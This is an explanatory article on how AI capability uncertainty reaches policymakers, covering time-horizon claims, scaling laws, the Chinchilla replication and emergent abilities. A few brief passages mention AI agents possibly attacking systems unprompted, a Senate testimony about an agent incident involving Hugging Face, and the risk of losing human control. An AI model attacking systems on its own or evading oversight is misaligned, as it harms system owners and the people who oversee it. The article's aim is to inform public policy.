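# Communicating AI capability uncertainty to non-specialist policymakers

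## What policymakers are told about AI, and by whom

Communicating AI capability uncertainty means telling policymakers what AI systems can do, what they may soon be able to do, and how sure anyone can be of either. These policymakers are legislators, ministers, regulators and the staff who brief them. Few of them have ever built or tested an AI model, so they depend on government scientists, academics, companies, campaign groups and others to explain the technical evidence. Policymakers in other fields also depend on advisers, but those advisers often have stronger evidence, such as randomised trials in medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so advice about it also has to draw on simulation, historical comparison and reasoned projection.

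### How developers make a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model can write text, produce code, answer exam questions or operate a computer, whereas older AI programs did one job. It is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets its strength. These numbers, with a few others, are the model's parameters. A leading model has billions or trillions of parameters, which training sets automatically. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, the developer's software has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The model's loss is a measure of how bad its predictions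 still are.

The third ingredient, after parameters and data, is compute, the amount of calculation. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, estimates that the largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate the loss to all three ingredients.

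Developers then refine the model in post-training. They can show it examples of good answers or reward it for answers that people prefer. In mathematics and code, where software can check the result, they can reward it for correct answers. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they do better when they have more compute for it. An agent is a model with a goal and tools such as a web browser and a memory.

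Developers choose a model's training data, objective and budget, but they don't specify everything the finished model will be able to do, and they discover its other abilities by testing it. Those abilities also depend on the model's tools and running time, so the same model can have quite different abilities in two products.

### Capability, tendency and risk

A capability is what a system can do when someone prompts and equips it well, while a tendency, or "propensity", is what it usually does. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and both depend on many factors outside the model.

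Computer security shows the difference between capability and tendency. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which shows capability. Whether an agent will attack a system without being told to is a question of tendency. That question came before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, when Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, testified about an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). How much harm these capabilities and tendencies cause depends on who has access to the model, what its safeguards stop and how fast defenders repair their software. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Bommasani and colleagues compare the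 problem to judging the danger of a knife, which is different on a playground than in general. They advise policymakers to ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people already accept from tools such as search engines.

A single success in testing shows that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only show that the testers used the wrong prompt. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that it is difficult to establish with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, which is often the assurance a regulator wants.

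### The advisers and their interests

AI capabilities are discovered through testing, and the companies do most of it, so they hold most of the knowledge. A developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up and how the model scored on internal tests. It keeps much of this private, and it may be using a stronger model in-house than any the public can buy. Company heads also issue some of the starkest warnings. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. Legislators have to weigh a figure like that knowing that its source is better informed than almost anyone outside the industry and has a large financial interest in what the law requires.

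Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and independent organisations like METR also test models. Universities supply much of the published research. Policymakers also hear from groups with a policy to promote. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* urges Congress to act on the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of leading developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. That may well be true, and it also supports the institute's case for audits.

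Primers for officials are rarely neutral either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, an eight-page booklet from 2026, presents three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but "normal" technology which institutions will absorb over decades, and that it may lead to systems far more capable than people. It makes recommendations of its own and also suggests questions for officials to ask anyone promoting a policy, such as what evidence would change that person's mind.

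The documents policymakers receive about AI come from fewer independent sources than their number suggests. The California report builds directly on the first International AI Safety Report. The California report's two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, are also in the writing group for the 2026 international edition, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, reviewed the California draft. A staff member who finds that the two reports agree therefore can't count them as two independent opinions.

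Policymakers have not settled who among them should receive advice on AI. After Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

### Four sources of uncertainty

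"It's uncertain" can mean at least four things, and a policymaker needs to know which, because further research helps with only some of them.

One source of uncertainty about AI capabilities is chance. An AI agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, because its output can vary even when the input is the same. Thousands of trials would give a precise estimate of the success rate, but they would not show whether the next attempt will succeed.

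Whether a particular model would help a novice make a biological weapon is a question with an answer, but nobody knows it yet. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out the possibility. Philosophers and statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and better studies can reduce it.

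Experts may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts think the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control are decades away, while others think these could cause society-wide harm within a few months. Averaging their answers would produce a date that neither group believes.

Finally, policymakers may be confused by terms that experts and laws define differently. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" to mean risk from the spread of AI through society and the economy. In the European Union's AI Act, the same term means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. An official who carries a finding from one text to the other would unknowingly apply it to a different kind of risk. "Artificial general intelligence" is worse, since experts do not agree on how to define or measure it.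 They disagree about when it will arrive partly because they disagree about what would count.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers' lack of knowledge matters more because they cannot just wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about the risks comes slowly. They warn that acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and that waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

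Bommasani and colleagues quote the 2025 edition of the international report, which weighed early action against delay slightly differently from the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition says early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary", while delay could make mitigation impossible if capabilities advanced suddenly. The introduction to the 2026 edition says early measures may be "ineffective or even harmful" and delay leaves societies "vulnerable", though the glossary keeps "unnecessary". Both wordings are reasonable, but a minister who read only the 2025 version would have more reason to act quickly.

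In both versions, policy has no effect on how quickly evidence appears. Bommasani and colleagues dispute this, arguing that a legislature can pass laws to produce evidence. Such laws could require developers to publish information, give outside researchers access, protect whistleblowers, and set up a system for reporting harm after release. Bommasani and colleagues also object to counting only observed harm as evidence, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

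This works well for risks that grow gradually, but less well if capabilities jump, because reports of harm then arrive after the harm. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that officials ask their advisers whether the decisive evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends "monitor-and-adapt" planning, in which a government prepares capacities useful in many possible futures, instead of betting on the most likely one, and adjusts as signs appear. Dutch flood planners already work this way. The paper contrasts this with the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. A register like that is poorly suited to dangers whose probability nobody can agree on.

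### One sentence on its way into law

Suppose a minister hears that "models will soon do a week's work unaided". Such a claim usually rests on a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When METR (2026) reviewed its method in March 2026, its test suite held about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the "week" was a projection. Measurement has not become easier since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities, in the rest of its title, as "getting harder to measure".

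"Unaided" has even less support. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a time horizon measures an amount of human work, not how long an agent can act autonomously. The AI usually finishes that work much faster than a person would. In a list of common misreadings that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original time-horizon study's main authors adds that the suite contains no tasks that involve interacting with a person. The figures therefore cannot show whether a model with a very long horizon could run a project alone or would need a manager's usual feedback.

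A claim that AI will "soon" complete 40-hour software tasks is incomplete without a success rate. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of 2025 completed software tasks of a little over two hours half the time, and tasks of about 25 minutes 80% of the time. They also report that task length was doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, reaching 40 hours would take a bit more than four doublings, or about 30 months, at a 50% success rate, and between six and seven doublings, or about 46 months, at 80%. The METR author mentions a sixfold rise over nine months, and at that pace both waits would be half as long. So on the 2025 figures, "soon" could mean anything from 15 months to nearly four years, even if the trend holds.

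Even careful writers can leave out the success rate. In their chapter on the years to 2030, Bengio and colleagues write that 80% is probably too low for many professional settings to let a system work by itself. Some twenty pages earlier, in a one-page list of key developments, they write that agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks. Few employers would call a worker reliable who failed at one job in five, and the METR author thinks that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. The summary that opens the 2030 chapter projects that agents will complete software tasks of several days. It includes the condition that progress continues at its current rate and the restriction to well-scoped software work, but omits the 80%. This could happen without any intent to mislead, because summaries have to be short.

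Newspaper reports may also leave out the kind of task. In December 2026 the Associated Press described leading models as "independently and expertly solving complex, multistep problems". Those models were newer and stronger than the ones of 2025, so the praise may be more justified, but a reader cannot tell which problems they solve or how often. The kind of problem matters. The METR author estimates that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

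Witnesses at a hearing can restore the missing qualifications. Painter told the senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do. A witness who kept to that standard would have to omit the "week", or present it as a projection and state the success rate.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December 2026, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before any release. Deciding whether to block a model requires a yes or no answer, so if a bill applied to models "capable of a week's work", its drafters would have to specify the success rate, the type of task and the amount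 of human help, or leave the regulator to do so. Bommasani and colleagues regard such legal cut-offs as imperfect but necessary, and advise legislators to include a way of changing them, including replacing the measure they are based on.

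## What scaling laws establish

Many claims that AI will keep improving are based on scaling laws, which describe a model's loss. A reader with a pocket calculator can follow both the claims and the laws.

### What loss measures

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text so far is "The committee will now hear from the first" and the next token is "witness". The loss on that token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, with the sign reversed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, 2.30 if it was 10%, 4.61 if it was 1%, and zero if it was 100%. Researchers average the loss over millions of tokens. The average of the three nonzero losses above is 2.53, which is about the loss a model would have if it gave equal probability to 13 tokens,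 including the right one.

The text can be a court judgment, a recipe or spam, and loss doesn't measure whether it is true. Loss also depends on which text the researchers chose and how their software splits it into tokens, so a committee can't compare one company's loss with another's.

### The 2020 power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they chose the model size well for each compute budget, the loss followed a power law:

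L = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C is compute and C₀ is a constant. The relationship is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, and it held over a range in which compute grew by a factor of 100 million. The model's proportions, such as how many layers it had for its size, made little difference.

The loss fell very regularly as compute increased, but slowly, because the exponent is only 0.050. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and doubling the compute lowers it by about 3%. To halve the loss, a developer would need roughly a million times (2²⁰) as much compute.

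Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the line could not continue forever, because language is partly unpredictable and so the loss can't reach zero. They also found that two of their equations contradict each other when extended far enough. Their compute law assumes that developers use most of any extra compute for bigger models, while the amount of training text grows slowly. Their data law gives the lowest loss that a given amount of text allows, and the compute law eventually gives a loss below that limit. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, with a model of about a trillion parameters, but warned that each figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point.

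10,000 petaflop-days is about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs use over 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. An adviser who extends the 2020 line to today's models goes well beyond the point where the 2020 paper predicted it would fail.

### How to spend a training budget

In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind gave a different answer to how compute should be divided between a bigger model and more text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. The 2020 paper's advice for ten times the compute was to make the model 5.5 times bigger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each.

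They traced much of the disagreement to the training schedule in the earlier experiments. A training run adjusts the parameters in smaller and smaller steps as it nears its planned end. The 2020 team used the same schedule for every model, and the loss partway through a long run is worse than the loss at the end of a shorter run planned to stop at that point. This made training on less text look worse than it was and contributed to the advice to favour model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also attributes the disagreement to losses measured early in training, before it had finished.

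DeepMind had already used the older approach to build Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would have performed better for the same compute. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried. One of their methods had used experiments of at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so training Chinchilla tested that method's prediction at nearly 200 times that scale. The loss still fell smoothly with compute, as the 2020 paper had found, but companies following that paper's advice on model size had been wasting much of their compute.

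One of the DeepMind team's three methods was to fit a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is that from limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND operations, since each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to adjust the model.

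Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP of compute. The size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Adding these to the constant 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

Suppose a company uses ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between model size and training text. The model grows to 221 billion parameters and the text to 4.4 trillion tokens. The size term falls to 0.056, the data term to 0.118, and the loss to 1.86.

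The smaller model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to choosing among 6.9 equally likely options, and the larger model's is equivalent to choosing among 6.5. On this formula, even a perfect predictor would face the equivalent of 5.4 options. Ten times the compute closes a little under 30% of the remaining gap, and the next tenfold increase closes a similar share of what is left. The calculation doesn't show what the larger model can newly do, though a minister might reasonably find the improvement in prediction small for the money. Small changes in average loss may go with large changes in particular abilities, but that is a separate question with its own evidence.

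### The replication

The formula and its constants spread widely, and it took two years for a published check to find that the constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reported the check in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they read the loss of each training run from the colour of its dot in the published chart and fitted the same formula to 240 of the runs.

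Besiroglu and colleagues doubted the confidence intervals that the DeepMind team had published. The interval for the exponent that describes how fast a developer should grow the model as compute increases ran from 0.454 to 0.455. They calculated that an interval that narrow would need about 600,000 training runs, while the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. When they estimated the interval themselves, it was about 50 times wider.

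One of the original paper's lead authors then confirmed the cause. The fitting software had averaged the errors where it should have summed them, which made the numbers so small that the software stopped before it had found the best fit. It also stopped early each time the team re-ran the fit to estimate the uncertainty, so the answers hardly moved and looked very certain. The paper introduced further error by rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Restoring the dropped digits throughout the formula changes Chinchilla's calculated loss from 1.94 to 1.92.

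The refitted constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table repeats the worked example with both sets of constants, using the unrounded values for the refit.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
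| A hundred times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Perfect predictor | no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

At ten times the compute, the two columns differ by 0.06, about as much as the improvement from the tenfold increase. The mistake could have led people to badly misjudge how much compute a given improvement requires, though not the direction of progress.

The correction strengthened the paper's main advice. The published constants imply about 70 tokens of text per parameter, but the refitted constants imply about 20, which matches the DeepMind team's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues still found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. At exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, the best model could have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

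### How far the curves can stretch

Even with the software fixed, it was unclear how much to trust an extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training results from earlier papers, including one from Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the Hoffmann formula to each in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run. In one set, the compute needed to reach the same loss was 14 times higher on the most pessimistic curve than on the most optimistic. In another, it was 146 times higher. A factor of 14 separates a $500 million training run from a $7 billion one.

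Some of that spread comes from the usual software again stopping short of the best fit, but better software would not remove all of it. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei kept only curves that were provably within 1% of the best possible fit, and two of those still gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75. This happens because the curve is flat. In the worked example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.07, so an error of only 0.07 in the predicted loss becomes a tenfold error in compute.

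The fitted curve also depends on the range of compute and on which training runs the researchers include, as Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*. In the DeepMind paper's appendix, fits to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of its results had already led to different projections. Researchers must also choose a formula, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines elements of the 2020 and 2022 laws. In most of the paper's comparisons, the new formula predicts unseen runs more accurately than the Hoffmann formula, in one case with about a sixth of the error, but a modified version of the Hoffmann formula is more accurate in some others.

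The simple rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data has held up better than exact predictions of loss. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the model sizes in the DeepMind paper were ambiguous, with discrepancies of up to 15%. They re-ran the analysis with each reading of the sizes and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time. When they deliberately introduced errors, getting every size wrong by the same percentage shifted the ratio but left it steady as compute grew, while errors that affected small and large models differently could make it drift up or down. They concluded that developers can still rely on the rule. This is compatible with the 14-to-146 result, because a developer can know roughly how to divide a budget without knowing what loss a model will reach at 300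 times the scale.

Real training runs give some further support. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Meituan, fitted the 2020 formulas to models of at most 60 million parameters and predicted the course of training for one with 33 billion. The prediction matched closely after the early phase. The paper also cites OpenAI's statement that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. These results are good evidence that a company with a stable method can at least sometimes forecast the loss of its own next model.

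A scaling law fitted to one developer's models is weaker evidence about another developer's. Su and colleagues found that the formula kept the same shape across set-ups, but its constants changed with the training text, how that text was split into tokens, and how much text the model reads at once. An official who wants a numerical forecast needs those constants, which companies often keep private.

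### What the formulas take for granted

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and that without one it is hard to know when to trust them. A fitted curve has only its record to support it, whereas a law of physics might justify a prediction far outside the range of the experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, suggests judging a fitted curve by whether it predicts new runs "at the scale where decisions will actually be made". The experiments above mostly used far less compute than the largest current training runs. Chinchilla, at the top of the DeepMind paper's range, used less than a hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the paper notes that it had only two comparable runs at that size.

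The formulas also assume that developers can get enough fresh text. Nearly all the evidence comes from runs that used less text than the developers had, so the models mostly trained on each passage once. The law does not cover repeated training on the same text, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged. Supply matters because, under their formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85, hardly better than the 1.86 that a balanced run would reach with ten times Chinchilla's compute.

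The amount of text a model needs is also uncertain. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, the DeepMind paper's three methods give 216 trillion, 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion tokens, the last from the faulty fit. Warnings that AI is about to run out of data, and assurances that it isn't, depend heavily on which figure the speaker uses. The amount needed also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study which found that with better text, a developer should spend relatively more on model size and less on the amount of text.

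Each curve describes one combination of network design, text mix and training method. A better combination gives a different curve, and the DeepMind team urged future researchers to look for one with steeper exponents. So the curve does not limit what later methods could achieve with the same compute, and it cannot be used to predict when those methods will come.

Finally, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. A model a tenth of Chinchilla's size, trained on ten times the text, would use the same training compute and cost about a tenth as much per token of output, but its loss, by the refitted constants, would be 2.03 instead of 1.97. For a product with millions of users,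 the savings may be worth the higher loss. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in loss, which matters for laws that use compute as a threshold.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Everything so far concerns pre-training. A later stage of training rewards the model for correct answers, which is a form of reinforcement learning, and its curves are different. For this stage, researchers usually plot the share of problems the model solves, which rises with compute and cannot exceed 100%.

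*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to this share. The curve's ceiling depends on the training method, and its midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 70%, and rises at a moderate rate (an exponent of 1). At the midpoint it solves 50% of the problems. It solves 66% with ten times that compute and just under 70% with a hundred times. If a company reported only the rise from 50% to 66%, readers could not tell that the gains were nearly over.

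The paper reports that curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched the final results, even in very large runs. It also reports that a method that looks better with little compute can turn out worse with a lot. So a small-scale test of two companies' methods may misidentify which one works better at large scale.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests the S-curve against a simpler formula in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. Both formulas fit the results almost perfectly until the plateau, which usually appears only late in training, later than most researchers can afford to train. But the S-curve levels off, while the simpler formula, extended far enough, predicts that the model will solve more than 100% of the problems. The paper's predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and on average scores,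 but varied more in coding and planning. A factor of two is much smaller than the factors of hundreds that advisers may hear about in pre-training.

The evidence is thinner still outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size follows a power law in compute there too, but notes that few researchers have studied the question. Researchers also can't simply add a reinforcement learning curve to a pre-training curve, because the first shows the number of problems solved and the second shows the average loss on text.

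Developers can also use more compute while the model is answering, by letting it write a longer chain of thought. None of the formulas above has a term for this. The extra compute is easy to estimate, at about two operations per parameter for each token. A model of Chinchilla's size that wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning would use about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about 84 million such answers would match the compute used to train it. The benefit is harder to predict. A model's training loss stays the same however long it reasons, even if its answers get better, so a forecast of what people will be able to do with it needs separate measurements at stated amounts of reasoning.

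### Before a committee

An adviser with five minutes to brief legislators could defensibly say, "When developers have used the same method with more compute and enough suitable text, their models have predicted text better. The gains shrink, but their size has often been predictable." The experiments from 2020 to 2024 support this statement, and the scaling formulas require each of its conditions.

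The adviser could add, "Nobody has a theory that predicts how far these curves will hold. At hundreds of times the compute, equally good fits can differ more than tenfold in their estimates of what the same result would require." If a legislator asks for the evidence, the adviser can give the range of 14 to 146.

Scaling laws concern loss and assume a supply of text, and the researchers who published them expected them to bend. They therefore don't guarantee that AI will keep getting more capable as long as companies keep spending. Nor do shrinking returns show that progress is about to stop. Returns have been shrinking by this measure since the first curve in 2020, and during that time developers have found better ways to divide their compute and have added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, neither of which the original curves cover.

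## From lower loss to specific abilities

Knowing that a model's loss will fall from 1.97 to 1.92 does not help a legislator judge whether the model will be able to write working malware or process benefit claims. Researchers call specific jobs like these downstream tasks. Predicting how well a model will do them takes a second step, from loss to ability, which has a much poorer record than forecasting the loss itself.

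### One task inside an average

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability the model gives to the right digit rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens drops from 2.30 to 0.11, but the overall average falls by only about 0.0002. In the worked example with the refitted constants, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.05. Learning arithmetic would account for less than half of one per cent of that, too little to notice on the loss curve.

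*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons for the gap. A model's loss varies between documents, and a task may resemble nothing in the training text, in which case success depends on how well the model generalises. Post-training widens the gap further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can substantially change performance on tasks while pre-training compute stays the same.

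### Forty-six tasks

Some researchers have still found that task scores follow loss closely. They apply a simple mathematical transformation to the loss, plot scores against the result and look for a straight line that they can extend to bigger models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this line appears in another team's published results on 46 tasks, many of them well-known tests. They sorted the tasks by the shape of the plot and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%.

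Scores on the other 28 tasks departed from the expected pattern in five ways. On some tasks, models with lower loss did worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, scores changed direction as loss fell, improved too noisily to be of much use, or showed no trend. The last group were "breakthrough" tasks, where scores followed an S-shaped curve. Someone who had seen only the flat early part would have little idea when scores would start to climb.

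The result can also depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models trained on different text, they need to measure loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues tried both ordinary web pages and code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one training set looked better than another when they measured loss on web pages and worse when they measured it on code, even though the models and their answers were the same.

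Lourie and colleagues then looked at ten tasks that two separate projects had both used. Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, showed a clean trend in one project and an up-and-down pattern in the other. The projects differed in several details, including how many answers the models could choose from. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. So among the 46 tasks, some that showed no trend might show one if researchers tested a wider range of models.

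Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from two existing projects, which may share biases they missed. They limit their conclusion to current practice and think that better measurement techniques may overcome the difficulties. Their figure is easy to misquote. It is a share of one list of tests, not the share on which models improve, since a breakthrough task counts as irregular even if models end up doing it well. It also describes how neatly a line fits existing results, and predicting the results of a model that nobody has trained yet is harder.

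### Abilities that appear suddenly

The breakthrough tasks have caused the most argument because they suggest that a dangerous ability could arrive without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

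"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, among its examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

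Experts can misread why a model fails at a task. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind, with about eight times the compute, and it beat chance. An adviser who told a committee in 2020 that such models could not do this task would have been wrong, even though this was the best explanation available at the time.

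Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability appears can change. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions helped only when they had about 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. A law that assumed an ability needs a certain amount of compute could therefore go out of date without anyone building a bigger model.

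### How much the scoring rule explains

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. The chance of completing the task correctly is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

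| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 70% hardly changes the last column, while raising it from 80% to 99%, a slightly smaller improvement, moves that column from 11% to 90%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions and 50% accuracy per step, there is a 91% chance that the model gets none completely right, and the testers may conclude that it lacks the ability.

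Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with multiplication and addition problems. As model size increased, scores jumped when the researchers gave credit only for fully correct answers, but improved steadily when they counted how much of each answer was wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on whole answers. The simple formula assumes that mistakes are independent. The models' mistakes were not, but the results still roughly followed the pattern the formula predicts.

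They then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which uses the probability a model gives each option, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks by counting an image as correct only if its error was below a cut-off. They knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

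Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers fell even while scores stayed near chance. They still thought that scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for why abilities emerge, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where a model only has to pick the right category. They also could not use the loss to predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

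The 2023 paper concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and states that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models cannot have them. An article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, was less careful. It quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", and suggests that we can perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. A staff member who read only the article would probably be more reassured than the paper justifies.

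If a criminal needs all ten steps of an attack to work, the last column of the table measures the danger. That column rises suddenly, so the smoother rise in accuracy per step should not reassure policymakers. Accuracy per step is still more useful as a warning, because it rises earlier. A regulator who wants early warning should ask developers for both measures.

### Jumps that remain

Du and colleagues argued that scoring doesn't fully explain why some abilities appear only below a certain loss. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems in each language, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues found the same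 turning point when they used the Brier score and the probability of the right answer. The Brier score had improved somewhat before that point, but they argue that this doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task.

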